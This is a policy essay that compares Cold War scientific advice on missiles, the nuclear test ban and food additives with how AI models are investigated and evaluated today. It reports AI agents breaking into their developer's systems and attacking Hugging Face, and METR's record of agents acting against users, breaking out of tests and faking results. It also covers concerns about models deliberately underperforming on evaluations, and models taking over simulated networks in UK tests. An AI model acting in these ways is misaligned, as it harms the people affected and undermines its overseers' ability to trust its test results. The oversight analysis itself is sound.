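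The main difference was who set the limits. Rathjens called the Omaha review "open ended". OpenAI, by contrast, decided which dates the investigators could examine, and the investigation covered seven specific questions. It excluded the agents' earlier misbehaviour during training and their later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. The investigators did not see OpenAI's separate report on the incident before it came out, and checking it was not part of their task. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that some matters remained undisclosed after both reports appeared.

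OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published version, except a general description of the terms. It let the investigators quote thirty passages of the agents' reasoning word for word, down from more than 100 in their private report to the company. They said OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where the report noted it. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, to help them read the records.

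The investigators could not run the main model involved. OpenAI told them that it had blocked its own researchers from using the model too. This was a serious limit, because the investigators could read what the agents had done but could not change the circumstances to see whether the model behaved differently. Rathjens's question about a Soviet Hiroshima was a simple test of that kind, and he needed only an atlas to run it.

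Several readers who commented on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, the copy of the report on the online forum LessWrong, praised the investigators but criticised the conditions of the investigation. One thought the team was far too small and its scope far too narrow. Another argued that nobody should call the work independent when OpenAI could edit the report and decide whether to invite METR again. That reader wanted the sort of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has in air crash investigations, and thought Congress should consider making such investigations compulsory after serious incidents.

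Wijk and colleagues had seen part of this problem themselves. They acknowledged that a critical report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this concern had affected some of their drafting and editing decisions, though they stood by their conclusions. Anyone who needed permission to return from the organization they were investigating would feel this kind of pressure. Kistiakowsky may have had reasons to be tactful with the Air Force, but he did not need Power's permission to return.

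### Powers that could replace the president's order

METR itself wants stronger terms. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, it has documented 44 incidents in which AI agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results. It wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones, and to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. A company could agree to all of this and then refuse after the next incident. Legislators would have to create several separate powers to make such investigations dependable.

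The most basic power is one like the European Commission's to demand a company's documents, including the results of tests on unreleased models. Anyone using such a power in the United States would need penalties for companies that withhold or falsify records. Otherwise, they would have to trust the records the company chose to provide.

Investigators would also need the right to run the model themselves and choose their own questions, because documents mostly show what a company thought to measure. The framework's 30-day window allows some outside testing, but only of models that a company submits. It would not help an investigator re-create an incident involving a model the company never meant to release.

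A third power would address the problem of knowing where to look, which the Navy solved for Eisenhower. AI companies have no rival service inside them with a reason to complain to the president. Compulsory reporting of serious incidents could partly fill that gap, as could legal protection for employees who report what their managers leave out. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* describes the AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill that would require the Commerce Department to tell congressional leaders when it receives a report of a serious incident.

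Companies would reasonably want protection for their trade secrets in return. The government could require anyone who sees the material to hold something like a clearance, with a legal duty of secrecy backed by penalties. The government would have to decide who gets one, because companies could otherwise keep out an expert who criticized them, much as officials removed Oppenheimer by withdrawing his clearance. How much these experts should be free to publish is a separate question.

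Some of this is already before Congress. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would require independent audits and security testing for frontier systems, according to Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules*. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the draft two days after Trump signed his order. A statute would also last longer than an order. Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 order on his first day back in office, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that some of the June order's tasks resemble those in Biden's.

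The best argument against compulsion is that it might make companies less open. METR's team was inside OpenAI about two weeks after the period it studied, and a company fighting a legal demand could easily delay access for longer than that. Companies might also write less down if they expected investigators to read it. A law could reduce that risk by requiring companies to keep records of how their agents behave, and companies could still invite outsiders in before the government insisted.

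Whoever holds these powers should also be able to show the evidence to the head of government's science adviser. Kistiakowsky could take what he had learned in Omaha, including secrets, straight to Eisenhower. Without a similar provision, a president's adviser on AI might have to rely on the same redacted report as everyone else.

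## Can scientists give a verdict while the evidence is changing?

The war plan that Kistiakowsky reviewed in Omaha was finished and on paper, but when PSAC advised Eisenhower on a nuclear test ban, much of the evidence did not exist yet. Each new batch of evidence changed the answer. Between March 1958 and February 1960, American scientists gave the government three quite different accounts of what a ban could control. All three were defensible on the data available, but the revision between the second and the third rested partly on a mistake that took years to come out.

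Fallout from nuclear tests created the pressure for a ban. In 1954 debris from a 15-megaton American test contaminated a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died. Eisenhower wanted to stop testing if he could be reasonably sure that the Soviet Union would stop too. The Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission wanted to keep testing. Monitors could detect a test in the atmosphere from its sound, its radio signal or its radioactive debris. But a deep underground test traps the debris, so monitors could detect it only from seismic waves, which earthquakes also produce.

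### One explosion and a 5-kiloton limit

Early in 1958 Killian set up a panel to find out whether anyone could police a ban. Its chairman was Hans Bethe, a Cornell physicist on PSAC who favoured arms control, and the Atomic Energy Commission and the Defense Department also had members. The panel had seismic data from one contained underground explosion. This was Rainier, a test of 1.7 kilotons in Nevada the previous September. (A kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb released about 15.)

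Even Rainier was hard to interpret. The Atomic Energy Commission first announced that no instrument more than 250 miles (about 400 kilometres) away had detected it. After seismologists protested, the commission raised the figure to 3,700 kilometres because of a recording made in Alaska. Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, point out that the same instrument recorded many other signals of similar size that day.

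Bethe's panel reported on 27 March. It thought 24 stations in the Soviet Union, backed by mobile inspection teams, could detect underground explosions down to one or two kilotons. It also judged that a ban would carry little risk for the United States and bring large political advantages. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) reports that the panel expected the United States to be ahead in nearly every weight class of weapon by the end of the year, so a freeze would preserve its lead.

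Edward Teller, who directed the Livermore weapons laboratory and opposed a ban, complained that the panel had ignored deliberate cheating. That seems a little unfair, because Brown and Bethe warned in *Concealment and Detection of Nuclear Tests Underground*, a secret appendix probably to the panel's report, that testing underground might be the most effective way to hide a test. But the panel had not foreseen how much further a determined cheat could go. Richards and Zavales instead criticize the panel for judging the politics of a ban without any diplomats or political scientists among its members.

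Scientists from East and West then met at the Conference of Experts in Geneva, from 1 July to 21 August 1958, to design a control system. John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, said the American delegates would treat the talks as purely technical and would not need political guidance. The Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, had at first refused to hold the talks because he thought a ban was a political question, and his delegation included a senior diplomat.

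The experts soon agreed on most of the methods for detecting nuclear tests. The CIA's *Policing Nuclear Test Ban* describes their agreement to use sound waves, radioactive debris, seismic waves and radio signals. Underground tests were the exception. The only accepted way to tell an explosion from an earthquake was the direction in which the ground first moved. An explosion pushes rock outwards on all sides, so the ground should first move upward at every station, while an earthquake first moves it downward at some. Applying this rule requires clear recordings from several directions, which a weak signal may not provide.

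The smallest explosion a system could identify therefore depended on how many stations it had. The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 control posts, spaced to detect tests in the atmosphere, and thought existing earthquake stations could detect the others. Two American physicists, Richard Latter of RAND and Harold Brown of Livermore, calculated that identifying 90 percent of events of 1 kiloton or more would take about 650 stations. The Soviets said they could not accept that many. William Penney, who led the British delegation, suggested 160 to 170 posts and ten ships, which he thought could identify 90 percent of events equivalent to 5 kilotons or more.

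Both sides agreed to recommend a system based on Penney's. They based the 5-kiloton limit in their report on what a network could achieve if it were of a size both governments might tolerate, so the limit was a political compromise as well as a technical estimate. Inspectors would have to visit the sites of the remaining 10 percent of events, but the experts did not settle how many events that would be. The Soviets expected about 20 a year and the Americans expected 100.

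### The Hardtack II tests

The day after the conference closed, Eisenhower announced that the United States would suspend testing for a year once treaty talks began on 31 October. All three nuclear powers then hurried to finish their tests. The American series in Nevada, Hardtack II, included seven underground explosions, five of which produced strong seismic waves.

American seismologists concluded from these that an explosion of a given size resembled a smaller earthquake than the Geneva experts had assumed. Small earthquakes are far more common than large ones, so many more natural events would look like possible tests. In January 1959 the chief American negotiator told his Soviet counterpart that the number of such events might be ten to fifteen times the earlier estimate.

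PSAC announced the gist of the new findings on 5 January. Most of its leading members wanted a test ban, and the announcement damaged their case, which is good evidence that they were not simply choosing facts to suit their politics. Dulles told Eisenhower on 12 January that the Soviets would see a breach of faith. By then the Soviet delegates in Geneva had called the new data a diversion, and they refused for months to discuss it.

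The Soviets turned out to be partly right. The Air Force office that tracked foreign nuclear tests had supplied the estimates of how often small earthquakes occurred in the Soviet Union, and those estimates were much too high. Burr and Montford write that some Air Force scientists had doubts at the time, but the work was so secret that several years passed before a re-examination found the error. PSAC's members had clearances and could see the estimates, but they needed more seismologists to check them, and secrecy prevented that.

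Meanwhile a panel of fourteen under the geophysicist Lloyd Berkner looked for ways to bring the limit back down. It submitted a preliminary report on 7 January, a special report on concealment in early March and a final report on 16 March. Two weeks later it added a list of basic research that seismologists needed to do. By then researchers at RAND thought better methods could lower the limit from about 20 kilotons back to about 5.

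The research started slowly. In January 1960 Kistiakowsky told senior officials that the programme, called Vela, had received little money and done little work, although the Defense Department had just provided $8 million. Soviet scientists had needled the American delegation about this. The government had argued for most of a year over a handful of explosions when it could have paid for better instruments.

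### Hiding a blast in a cavity

Teller had suggested to scientists at RAND that a cheat might muffle an underground explosion. Albert Latter and three colleagues worked out the theory, which RAND published in March 1959. An explosion packed tightly into rock crushes and cracks the rock around it, sending out strong seismic waves. In a large enough cavity, the gas spreads out before it reaches the walls, so the pressure on them is much lower. The rock flexes and springs back without breaking, and the waves are far weaker. Latter called this decoupling and calculated that it could shrink the signal by a factor of up to 300.

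A 20-kiloton device exploded in the ordinary way in rock like Rainier's would register a seismic magnitude of roughly 4.75. Decoupling would make the signal 300 times smaller. Each whole unit of magnitude means ground motion ten times larger, so the magnitude would fall by log₁₀ 300, or about 2.5 units, to about 2.3. If the signal is proportional to the yield, the decoupled explosion would look like an ordinary explosion of about 67 tons (20,000 tons divided by 300). Penney's system was meant to identify explosions 75 times as large as that.

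A cheat would not need the full effect, because a fourfold reduction would bring 20 kilotons down to the 5-kiloton limit. This made the results of Cowboy, a series of experiments with chemical explosives in a salt mine, especially awkward for supporters of a ban. *Concealment of Underground Explosions* (1960) reports that the muffling weakened gradually, rather than suddenly disappearing, when the blast strained the rock beyond its elastic limit. It concludes that a 20-kiloton device in a cavity no larger than some that already existed could escape detection by the Geneva system.

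It was less clear that a country could build such a cavity in secret. Kistiakowsky reported an estimated cost of 25 million for a hole that could hold a 70-kiloton explosion (the minutes print a pound sign, though he probably meant dollars). The builders would also have to dispose of the rock or salt they dug out. Allen Dulles, the director of central intelligence, told officials in June 1959 that digging on that scale would be fairly easy to spot, but Thomas Gates of the Defense Department was less sure. Whether the theory made a test ban unworkable therefore depended on engineering and intelligence-gathering as well as physics.

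### One set of data, two formulas

In November 1959 the Soviets finally agreed to discuss the new evidence, and the two sides' experts spent weeks in Geneva arguing about it. Barth's *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* reconstructs the talks from the verbatim records. The experts disagreed about almost everything, including the American seismograph, which the Soviets said distorted the signals.

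Their most important dispute was over how to convert an explosion's yield into a magnitude. Carl Romney, a Defense Department seismologist, used all the readings and found that M = 3.65 + log Y, where Y is the yield in kilotons. Yurii Riznichenko threw out readings he considered unreliable, including those from two Californian stations and all from a certain range of distances. He also left out the smaller explosions. His formula was M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y.

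The two lines cross at about 45 kilotons, so the experts nearly agreed about large explosions. For one kiloton, Romney's formula gives a magnitude of 3.65 and Riznichenko's gives 4.2. That gap of about half a unit greatly changed the number of earthquakes that monitors might mistake for a test. In 1958 the experts had estimated that 10,000 earthquakes a year worldwide were larger than a one-kiloton explosion. The Americans now estimated 25,000, while the Soviets lowered their estimate to 7,400 and finally to 3,000.

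Each delegation accused the other of fitting the data to its politics. John Tukey, an American statistician, said that most of his profession would look at anyone using the Soviet procedure "in a very peculiar way". Yevgeny Fedorov, who led the Soviet side, asked whether Latter had come to help end testing or to prevent that. Robert Gilpin, who doubted that scientists could separate such advice from politics, mainly blamed the Soviets. Barth, who is more careful, found that Fedorov's team defended the 1958 report at all costs, but he found nothing in the official records to show that they did not believe what they said.

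In the American delegation, Bethe wanted a ban and Latter publicly opposed one, yet they defended the decoupling theory together. Domestic politics did not decide what either man thought of the physics. Even so, no expert from either country took the other country's side on the seismic data. The Americans distrusted the Soviet government and wanted proof that a system would work, while the Soviets wanted a treaty soon and asked for proof that the 1958 system would not. With only five useful explosions and several incompatible magnitude scales, neither group could supply the proof the other demanded.

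The Cowboy tests supported the Americans on decoupling. One Soviet expert had suggested that a large cavity might instead make the signal stronger. But the Soviets had good reason to distrust the American earthquake counts. A president who listened only to his own delegation would have been wrong about one of these two issues.

### Where to draw the line

By January 1960 the talks needed a proposal that did not depend on settling this dispute. One possibility was to ban only underground tests that produced a seismic signal above a certain magnitude. Nobody would then have to agree on how many kilotons a signal represented. Kistiakowsky had a group of scientists, including Brown, Romney, Tukey and the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky, work out the details, and he took the result to senior officials on 8 January.

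The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group* includes the figures he handed out. They are yearly averages for the Soviet Union, and the last column is for rock like that at the Rainier test.

| Magnitude | Earthquakes above it | Unidentified, with a full network | Unidentified, with stations only in the USSR and US | Equivalent yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
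| 5.25 | 32 | 3 | 8 | 110 kilotons |
| 5.00 | 59 | 8 | 27 | 43 kilotons |
| 4.75 | 105 | 25 | 70 | 19 kilotons |
| 4.50 | 185 | 95 | 150 | 8 kilotons |
| 4.25 | 335 | 245 | 300 | 3.3 kilotons |
| 4.00 | 580 | 490 | 545 | 1.45 kilotons |

Going down a quarter of a unit in magnitude nearly doubles the number of earthquakes, and the number of unidentifiable ones rises even faster at first. Kistiakowsky's paper warned that the counts at lower magnitudes could be wrong by a factor of two. Those counts also relied on Air Force assumptions about Soviet earthquakes, so they may contain part of the earlier mistake.

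The group recommended a limit of 4.75. Kistiakowsky told the officials that this "did not represent a purely technical judgment". In his paper, he explained that a higher limit would legalise large explosions that the system could have controlled, and would leave little reason to put inspectors in the Soviet Union. A lower one would require too many inspections and give a cheat more reason to dig a cavity. He thought that at 4.75 even a hidden 70-kiloton test would teach a cheat little more than the legal tests would. The scientists could say what each limit would lead to, but they could not determine from the table which consequences were worse.

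He then offered three ways to set the number of inspections, and called them non-scientific estimates. The United States could ask to inspect 10 percent of all earthquakes above the limit, 20 percent of the unidentified ones, or ten events a year. All three came to between 5 and 14 inspections a year.

Gates, by then secretary of defense, replied on 12 January with a staff paper that called this arbitrary. It proposed a limit of 5.00, with inspection of every event above it that the system could not identify. The paper presented this as the only approach that respected the scientific facts. But it also said, for a reason unrelated to seismology, that the limit should be high enough to allow the United States to carry out certain tests of its own.

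Spurgeon Keeny answered for Kistiakowsky's office in *Memorandum for the Record by Keeny*. He argued that inspectors did not need to catch every violation, because one secret test would hardly threaten the United States and a useful programme would take several. If inspectors visit 20 percent of suspicious events at random and always recognise a test when they visit one, the chance that they miss all of *n* tests is 0.8ⁿ. Their chance of catching at least one is therefore 20 percent for a single test, 67 percent for five and 89 percent for ten. Using intelligence to choose the sites would improve those odds, and the Soviets could not know by how much.

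Keeny and the Defense Department were using the same table, but the argument had moved from detection to how much risk of undetected cheating the country should accept and how badly it wanted a treaty. Christian Herter, then acting secretary of state, had already reported in March 1959 that Eisenhower wanted only "a reasonable level of deterrence". John McCone, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, called that a new concept. In June, officials had been discussing 100 inspections a year for a ban on all tests, but even that was not quite enough for McCone.

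At the January meeting, McCone also asked whether the military's need for "elbow room" was a legitimate reason to move the limit. Douglas Dillon, the acting secretary of state, said they could move it somewhat for that reason, and that the exact number mattered little as long as it still justified a control system. McCone preferred 5.00 but said he could accept 4.75.

On 11 February 1960 the United States proposed to ban all tests in the atmosphere and the oceans, tests at high altitude, and underground tests above magnitude 4.75, keeping Kistiakowsky's number. That spring the three powers agreed in outline to a ban on tests above a limit and a temporary halt to smaller ones. They still had to settle the number of inspections and the length of the halt when the Soviet Union shot down an American spy plane on 1 May, and the summit at which Eisenhower had hoped to complete the agreement collapsed.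 The 1963 treaty did not ban underground tests.

### Teller's objection

Teller thought the approach favoured the side that cheated. He compared it to Prohibition, in which "the bootlegger has a great advantage" over the police. The police have to publish their methods, so the bootlegger can study them and look for a gap. The United States would probably keep its word because its press and Congress would expose a secret test, but the Soviet government faced no such check. Teller also wanted to develop small battlefield and defensive weapons, whose tests would be the easiest to hide. He pointed out that nobody in Washington knew how far the Soviets had got with them.

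He was right that the Geneva experts had not seriously considered evasion, and his suggestion to RAND led to real physics. But his estimates grew quickly. In September 1958 he spoke of cutting the signal to a third or a tenth, and within months the theory allowed for a reduction by a factor of 300. In August 1958, Carson Mark of Los Alamos had disputed even the general idea.

Bethe disagreed with Teller mainly about how much a country could gain from a hidden test, which better seismographs could not settle. Bethe told Herter in November 1958 that the United States already had weapons "of every type in every yield", so small improvements on either side would not matter much. If he was right, a system that missed small tests was good enough, but it was dangerous if small weapons were going to decide a future war, as Teller's argument implied.

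In the same September discussion, Teller suggested a partial ban that would allow tests the system could not detect, or tests below a stated size, rather than insisting on perfect detection. The February 1960 proposal was much closer to this than to the complete ban that Bethe's panel had favoured. Doubts about the evidence had moved the policy towards the position of those who wanted to keep testing, even though part of the doubt came from a counting error.

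Detection later improved more than the pessimists expected. The Defense Department increased its spending on seismological research more than thirtyfold in the early 1960s. Richards and Zavales write that by the late 1960s seismologists could monitor tests as well as the United States had demanded in 1963, even without the network the Geneva experts had designed. With that network they would have done about ten times better. Kennedy's negotiators had treated the limits of seismology in 1963 as lasting, when they were partly the result of low spending.

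### The verdict on Claude Mythos 5.2

An AI evaluation can mislead in the same way as a seismograph that records nothing. If a model fails at a dangerous task, it may be unable to do the task, or the testers may not have found the right instructions, software tools or human partner. The test shows only what the model did on one occasion, and users may find ways to get more out of it after the company releases it.

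Anthropic's judgement of its newest model is a good example. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the release on 9 November. Fable and Mythos are the same model, but Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity, and only approved organisations can use Mythos. Before release, Anthropic had to decide whether the model had crossed either of the company's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons.

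Anthropic explained these two thresholds when it released the previous version in September. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches the second, CB-2, if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. The company judged that Mythos 5.2 had still not reached CB-2.

*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes much of the evidence. Participants used Mythos 5.2 on two demanding scientific problems, one involving bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and the other rare earths, presumably as harmless stand-ins for weapons work. Graders estimated that reproducing the results without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model.

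These results would worry most people, but no report has yet scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.2 kept making subtle errors of judgement, such as relying on loosely relevant papers or overrating the novelty of small variations. It concluded that the model is very good at reviewing literature and analysing data but poor at telling which technical details matter.

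The participants also had trouble with the software, and Anthropic said some of this was not necessarily the model's fault. A team with better tools might therefore have done better with the same model. Soviet scientists had similarly complained that a poor American seismograph could make the evidence look weaker than it was, though they wanted to show that detection was easy.

Mowshowitz agreed that the model had probably not crossed CB-2, but he objected that Anthropic had not explained what result would have counted as crossing it. The numbers go up with each model, and Anthropic then decides whether they have gone up enough. He expects someone will eventually find a way around the models' weaknesses and produce a sudden jump, and he was "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance".

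Anthropic's confidence in its own findings has varied. In June 2026 it called its finding that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It added that a version without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September it reached the same finding for Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty". MCNAIR, an outside group, reviewed that decision in *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*. It was concerned that the finding depended on exercises with a few experts, who may not have got the best out of the model, and that no third party had checked the finding.

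### A trial with 153 novices

Most evidence about AI and biology comes from written tests, in which the best models now beat experts. These results do not show that a person with a model can do the laboratory work, which requires steady hands, judgement about cultures that look wrong, and weeks of patience. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) tested this directly. Earlier studies of hands-on work had involved ten people or fewer, or had been short.

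The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group could use AI models from mid-2025 and the internet, and the other could use only the internet. Both groups worked in a real laboratory on five tasks that together resembled the steps needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers registered their plan in advance and fixed the statistical analysis before they knew who was in which group. Independent judges decided who had succeeded.

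The models made no significant difference. Four people in the AI group (about 5 percent) completed the core set of tasks, compared with five of the others (about 7 percent). With numbers this small, the trial could hardly have detected a moderate benefit on this measure. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. When the researchers combined the results, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.6.

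This is stronger evidence than a written test, and it should make people less sure that high scores mean real danger. But it covers only novices using models that are now more than a year old. It bears on CB-1, which Anthropic already treats its recent models as having reached, and offers little guidance on whether Mythos 5.2 could replace a rare expert. In 1958, people likewise had to extrapolate from Rainier, a single careful measurement, to cases it had not tested.

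### Where the comparison breaks down

The test-ban scientists had a similar problem to Mowshowitz and Hong's team. They too had to advise before the evidence was in, and they found that their methods of measurement affected their conclusions. They also worried about deliberate concealment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists related concerns in its chapter on misaligned models, including that models may have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes, or may notice more often that they are being tested. If a model deliberately did badly on an evaluation, its score would understate its abilities, much as decoupling an underground nuclear explosion weakens its seismic signal.

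Unlike AI research, seismology rested on a settled physical theory. Scientists knew how waves travel through rock, and they disagreed about the measurements to put into the equations. Latter could calculate the effect of a cavity before anyone had dug one, Bethe could check the calculation despite disliking its consequences, and scientists on Cowboy could test it with ordinary explosives. AI researchers have no equation that predicts, from a model's size or its score on a written test, how much it would help someone in a laboratory.

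Without such a theory, testers cannot say how good their tests are. Penney could estimate that his system would identify 90 percent of events above 5 kilotons. Critics could check that figure against new data, as they did after Hardtack II, even though some of their own numbers were wrong. Anthropic cannot estimate what share of models at CB-2 its exercise would catch, because no one has a collection of such models to try it on. Its finding that Mythos 5.2 falls short of CB-2 is therefore harder to interpret than a seismograph's failure to detect an explosion.

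AI testers can experiment more freely than the seismologists could. The Americans could not set off a test explosion in the Soviet Union to see what their instruments recorded, and after October 1958 they were not setting off nuclear explosions anywhere. An evaluator with access to a model can run it thousands of times, give it better tools, and train it further to see whether hidden abilities appear. Trials with people are much slower, but another team could repeat Hong's with current models and more participants.

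Kistiakowsky's January paper also suggests a better way to present an uncertain verdict. He gave officials the likely results of six possible limits, told them how far off the figures might be, and said which part of his recommendation was not technical. Before testing a model, an AI company could similarly publish which results would change its mind and why it chose them. That would answer Mowshowitz's complaint about the missing threshold. It would also let a government disagree with the company about how much risk to accept without disputing the biology.

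A single threshold may be too crude. The forum post *Do AI Biorisk Thresholds Need Intermediate Warning Levels* observes that Anthropic added protections for Mythos 5 in response to both thresholds, although it judged that the model had crossed only the first. The post proposes warning levels between the two, based on how far a model removes particular obstacles to making a weapon. Dillon suggested something similar in 1960, when he wanted to tell the public that the limit would fall as detection improved. Gates objected that this would amount to admitting that the first limit was too high.

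The Defense Department's paper would have allowed changes to the limit only if every country in the treaty agreed. That might have made the limit almost impossible to lower, but it would also have kept any country from loosening it alone. Anthropic sets its thresholds in its own policy, and it revised the one for novel weapons in August 2026, three months before it judged Mythos 5.2.

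## Can advice keep pace with the technology?

Some PSAC panels reported within weeks, while the study of a new particle accelerator took about sixteen months. Whether advice arrives in time depends on what changes while the advisers work, as PSAC's response to a food scare in 1959 showed.

### The cranberry scare of 1959

On 9 November 1959, seventeen days before Thanksgiving, Arthur Flemming, the secretary of health, education and welfare, held one of his weekly press conferences. Carl Anthony Online's *"A Nation without Cranberry Sauce!"* (2014) recounts that he said the Food and Drug Administration wanted shops to stop selling cranberries grown in Washington and Oregon in 1958 and 1959. The berries might contain the weedkiller aminotriazole, and two shipments had tested positive. In the Past Lane's *The Great Cranberry Scare of 1959* adds that he urged Americans to "be on the safe side"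 and avoid cranberries until the government had tested the crop.

Government chemists had found that aminotriazole caused thyroid cancer in laboratory animals. The Harvard Crimson's *Cranberry Bog* (1959), published a week later at Kistiakowsky's university, joked that Flemming had given growers "the short end of the wishbone".

Flemming was relying on the Delaney clause, which was only a year old. The clause prohibited officials from treating any food additive as safe "if it is found to induce cancer when ingested by man or animal", as quoted by UF/IFAS (2024), the University of Florida's agricultural institute. It applied to any amount, however small. According to In the Past Lane, Flemming misread the clause. Congress had dealt with pesticides on raw crops in a separate part of the food law, which let officials set a permitted level.

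Although the warning covered only two states, sales of fresh cranberries fell by 73 percent, and some grocers stopped stocking them. Americans ate most of their cranberries during the holidays, so growers could not make up the sales later. Officials cleared many batches shortly before Thanksgiving, but by then many shoppers had decided to do without. The government eventually paid growers more than $8 million in compensation, according to Becky Little's short history of the scare. Little also notes that scientists later questioned whether the berries had contained enough aminotriazole to harm anyone.

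The government had two years' notice that aminotriazole was reaching food before the public became alarmed in 1959. According to Perishable Pundit, a trade website for the fruit and vegetable business, officials had approved the weedkiller for use after the harvest, but some growers sprayed earlier because it improved their yields. The FDA seized 3 million pounds of cranberries in 1957. In the two years that followed, the government could have asked PSAC about small doses of such chemicals.

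Kistiakowsky had been special assistant for less than four months when Flemming spoke. PSAC, which he chaired, convened a panel on food additives, which dated its report 9 May 1960, six months after the press conference. That was far too late to help anyone selling cranberries in 1959, but several months before the next harvest, when the same question could come up again.

The law changed much more slowly. In December 1981, Congress's auditing office reported that food safety experts agreed the clause was too inflexible but disagreed about what should replace it (GAO 1981). Congress did not exempt pesticides from the clause until 1996. Little describes this as a repeal, but the clause still applied to other additives. The Food and Drug Law Institute's *Food Additive Reform* describes how the FDA had to withdraw approval from several artificial flavours about sixty years after the clause became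 law, even though the agency's own assessments had found no risk to public health.

PSAC's panel took six months to give its advice, and Congress took another 36 years to change the rule for pesticides, so faster advice would have made little difference to when the rule changed.

### PSAC's pace and the pace of weapons

Other PSAC studies of large public questions took about as long. Donald Hornig's panel on human spaceflight reported in December 1960, seven months after NASA submitted the budget request that had alarmed Eisenhower. The committee's report on pesticides came out under Kennedy on 15 May 1963, less than eight months after Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* reached bookshops. Kennedy was willing to act on the advice and turned it into instructions almost immediately. In his statement at the front of the report, he wrote that he had already asked the agencies to carry out its recommendations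 (President's Science Advisory Committee, 1963).

The weapons that PSAC reviewed took years to build, even in crash programmes such as Atlas and Polaris. The Air Force ordered full development of Atlas, the first American intercontinental missile, in January 1955, and the first ones were ready for use in autumn 1959. The Navy began the Polaris submarine missile in December 1956 and sent it on patrol in November 1960.

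A six-month study lasted about a tenth as long as the development of Atlas. A panel could visit the contractors, write its report and wait for the president to read it before the missile's design was final. The ballistic missile panel reported four times between March 1958 and April 1959, and the main facts did not change completely between reports. This gave the scientists time to be careful. They did less well when the evidence changed within months, as it did in the test-ban talks.

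### How fast AI models change

Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November 2026, the company's fourth model in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). At that rate, Google would have released about fifteen models while the food additives panel was at work.

Counting releases exaggerates the speed of change, though. Neon scored 61 on Artificial Analysis's general index, one point more than Gemini 4 Carbon, and cost about 17 percent less per task. An adviser who had studied Carbon would not have had to start over with Neon. Companies can also develop several models at once, so the gap between two releases can be shorter than the time it takes to build either.

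The UK AI Security Institute's tests of hacking ability are a better measure, because they show when models can do something they could not do before. The institute builds "ranges", which are simulated computer networks for a model to attack. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a small company's network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, from first looking around to full control, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours.

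AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish this range, in three of its ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. The institute cautioned that nobody was defending the network and that the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. Mythos Preview also failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reports that a later version finished the first range in six of ten attempts and also completed Cooling Tower.

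The institute had expected to need harder tests, so it built several in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defence agency. The hardest, Zero Energy, had stronger security and no deliberate way in. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that the institute and SpecterOps, a security firm, spent five months designing, building and securing it.

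Two OpenAI models beat the Zero Energy range the first time the institute used it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6 Astra typically took 42.6 hours and cost $429, and GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote: "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

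These results are also limited because the institute had turned off the models' safeguards against misuse, no defenders were active, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended. Still, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a rapid advance since April, because the models found routes into the network that its designers had not put there.

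| What happened | From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSAC's food additives report | Flemming's warning, November 1959 | Report, May 1960 | 6 months |
| PSAC's spaceflight report | NASA's budget request, May 1960 | Report, December 1960 | 7 months |
| Atlas missile | Full development, January 1955 | Ready for use, autumn 1959 | Nearly 5 years |
| Polaris missile | Start of programme, December 1956 | First patrol, November 1960 | 4 years |
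| UK AISI's network tests | A model finishes the small range, April 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra beats the hardest range, November 2026 | 7 months |

If a panel had started work when the institute published its April result and had taken as long as the food additives panel, it would have reported in October that the best model could take over a small, weakly defended network about three times in ten. In November GPT-6.2 Astra took over a much better defended network every time. The panel's work would have been sound, but a minister who relied on it would have badly underestimated the danger.

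### The Super Intelligence Force

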